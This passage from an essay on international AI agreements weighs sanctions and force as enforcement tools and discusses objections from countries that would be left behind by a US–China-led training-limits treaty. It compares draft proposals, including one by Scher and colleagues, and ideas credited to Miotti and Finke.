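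Sanctions have a mixed record even against weaker states. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, but ten years later Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Force, like sabotage between great powers, would become less useful as AI training got cheaper and moved to smaller sites.

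### The objection from countries left behind

India has long objected that the NPT allows some countries to have nuclear weapons but not others. Belfield expects similar complaints about an AI agreement, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might resent new conditions.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is formally fairer than the NPT because its training limits also apply to the United States and China. But those two countries would keep the strongest existing models and most of the chips, approve everyone else's larger training runs, and be able to amend the agreement without the other members' consent. Scher and colleagues reply that this reflects where power already lies, that a small council can act quickly, and that the council could admit more countries later. Countries such as India or Saudi Arabia might agree that this describes the situation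 accurately and still refuse to sign.

Some changes would make the agreement easier to accept. The council could include countries that don't build frontier models, and members could share access to the models that the United States and China keep. Miotti's treaty promises to share the benefits of safe AI but leaves the details to later negotiations. An end date like Finke's would also help, since a government can defend five years of restraint more easily than an indefinite disadvantage. But after five years, the countries with the most chips could start the next large training runs first, so a country that started behind would probably want chips or guaranteed computing time before agreeing to wait.
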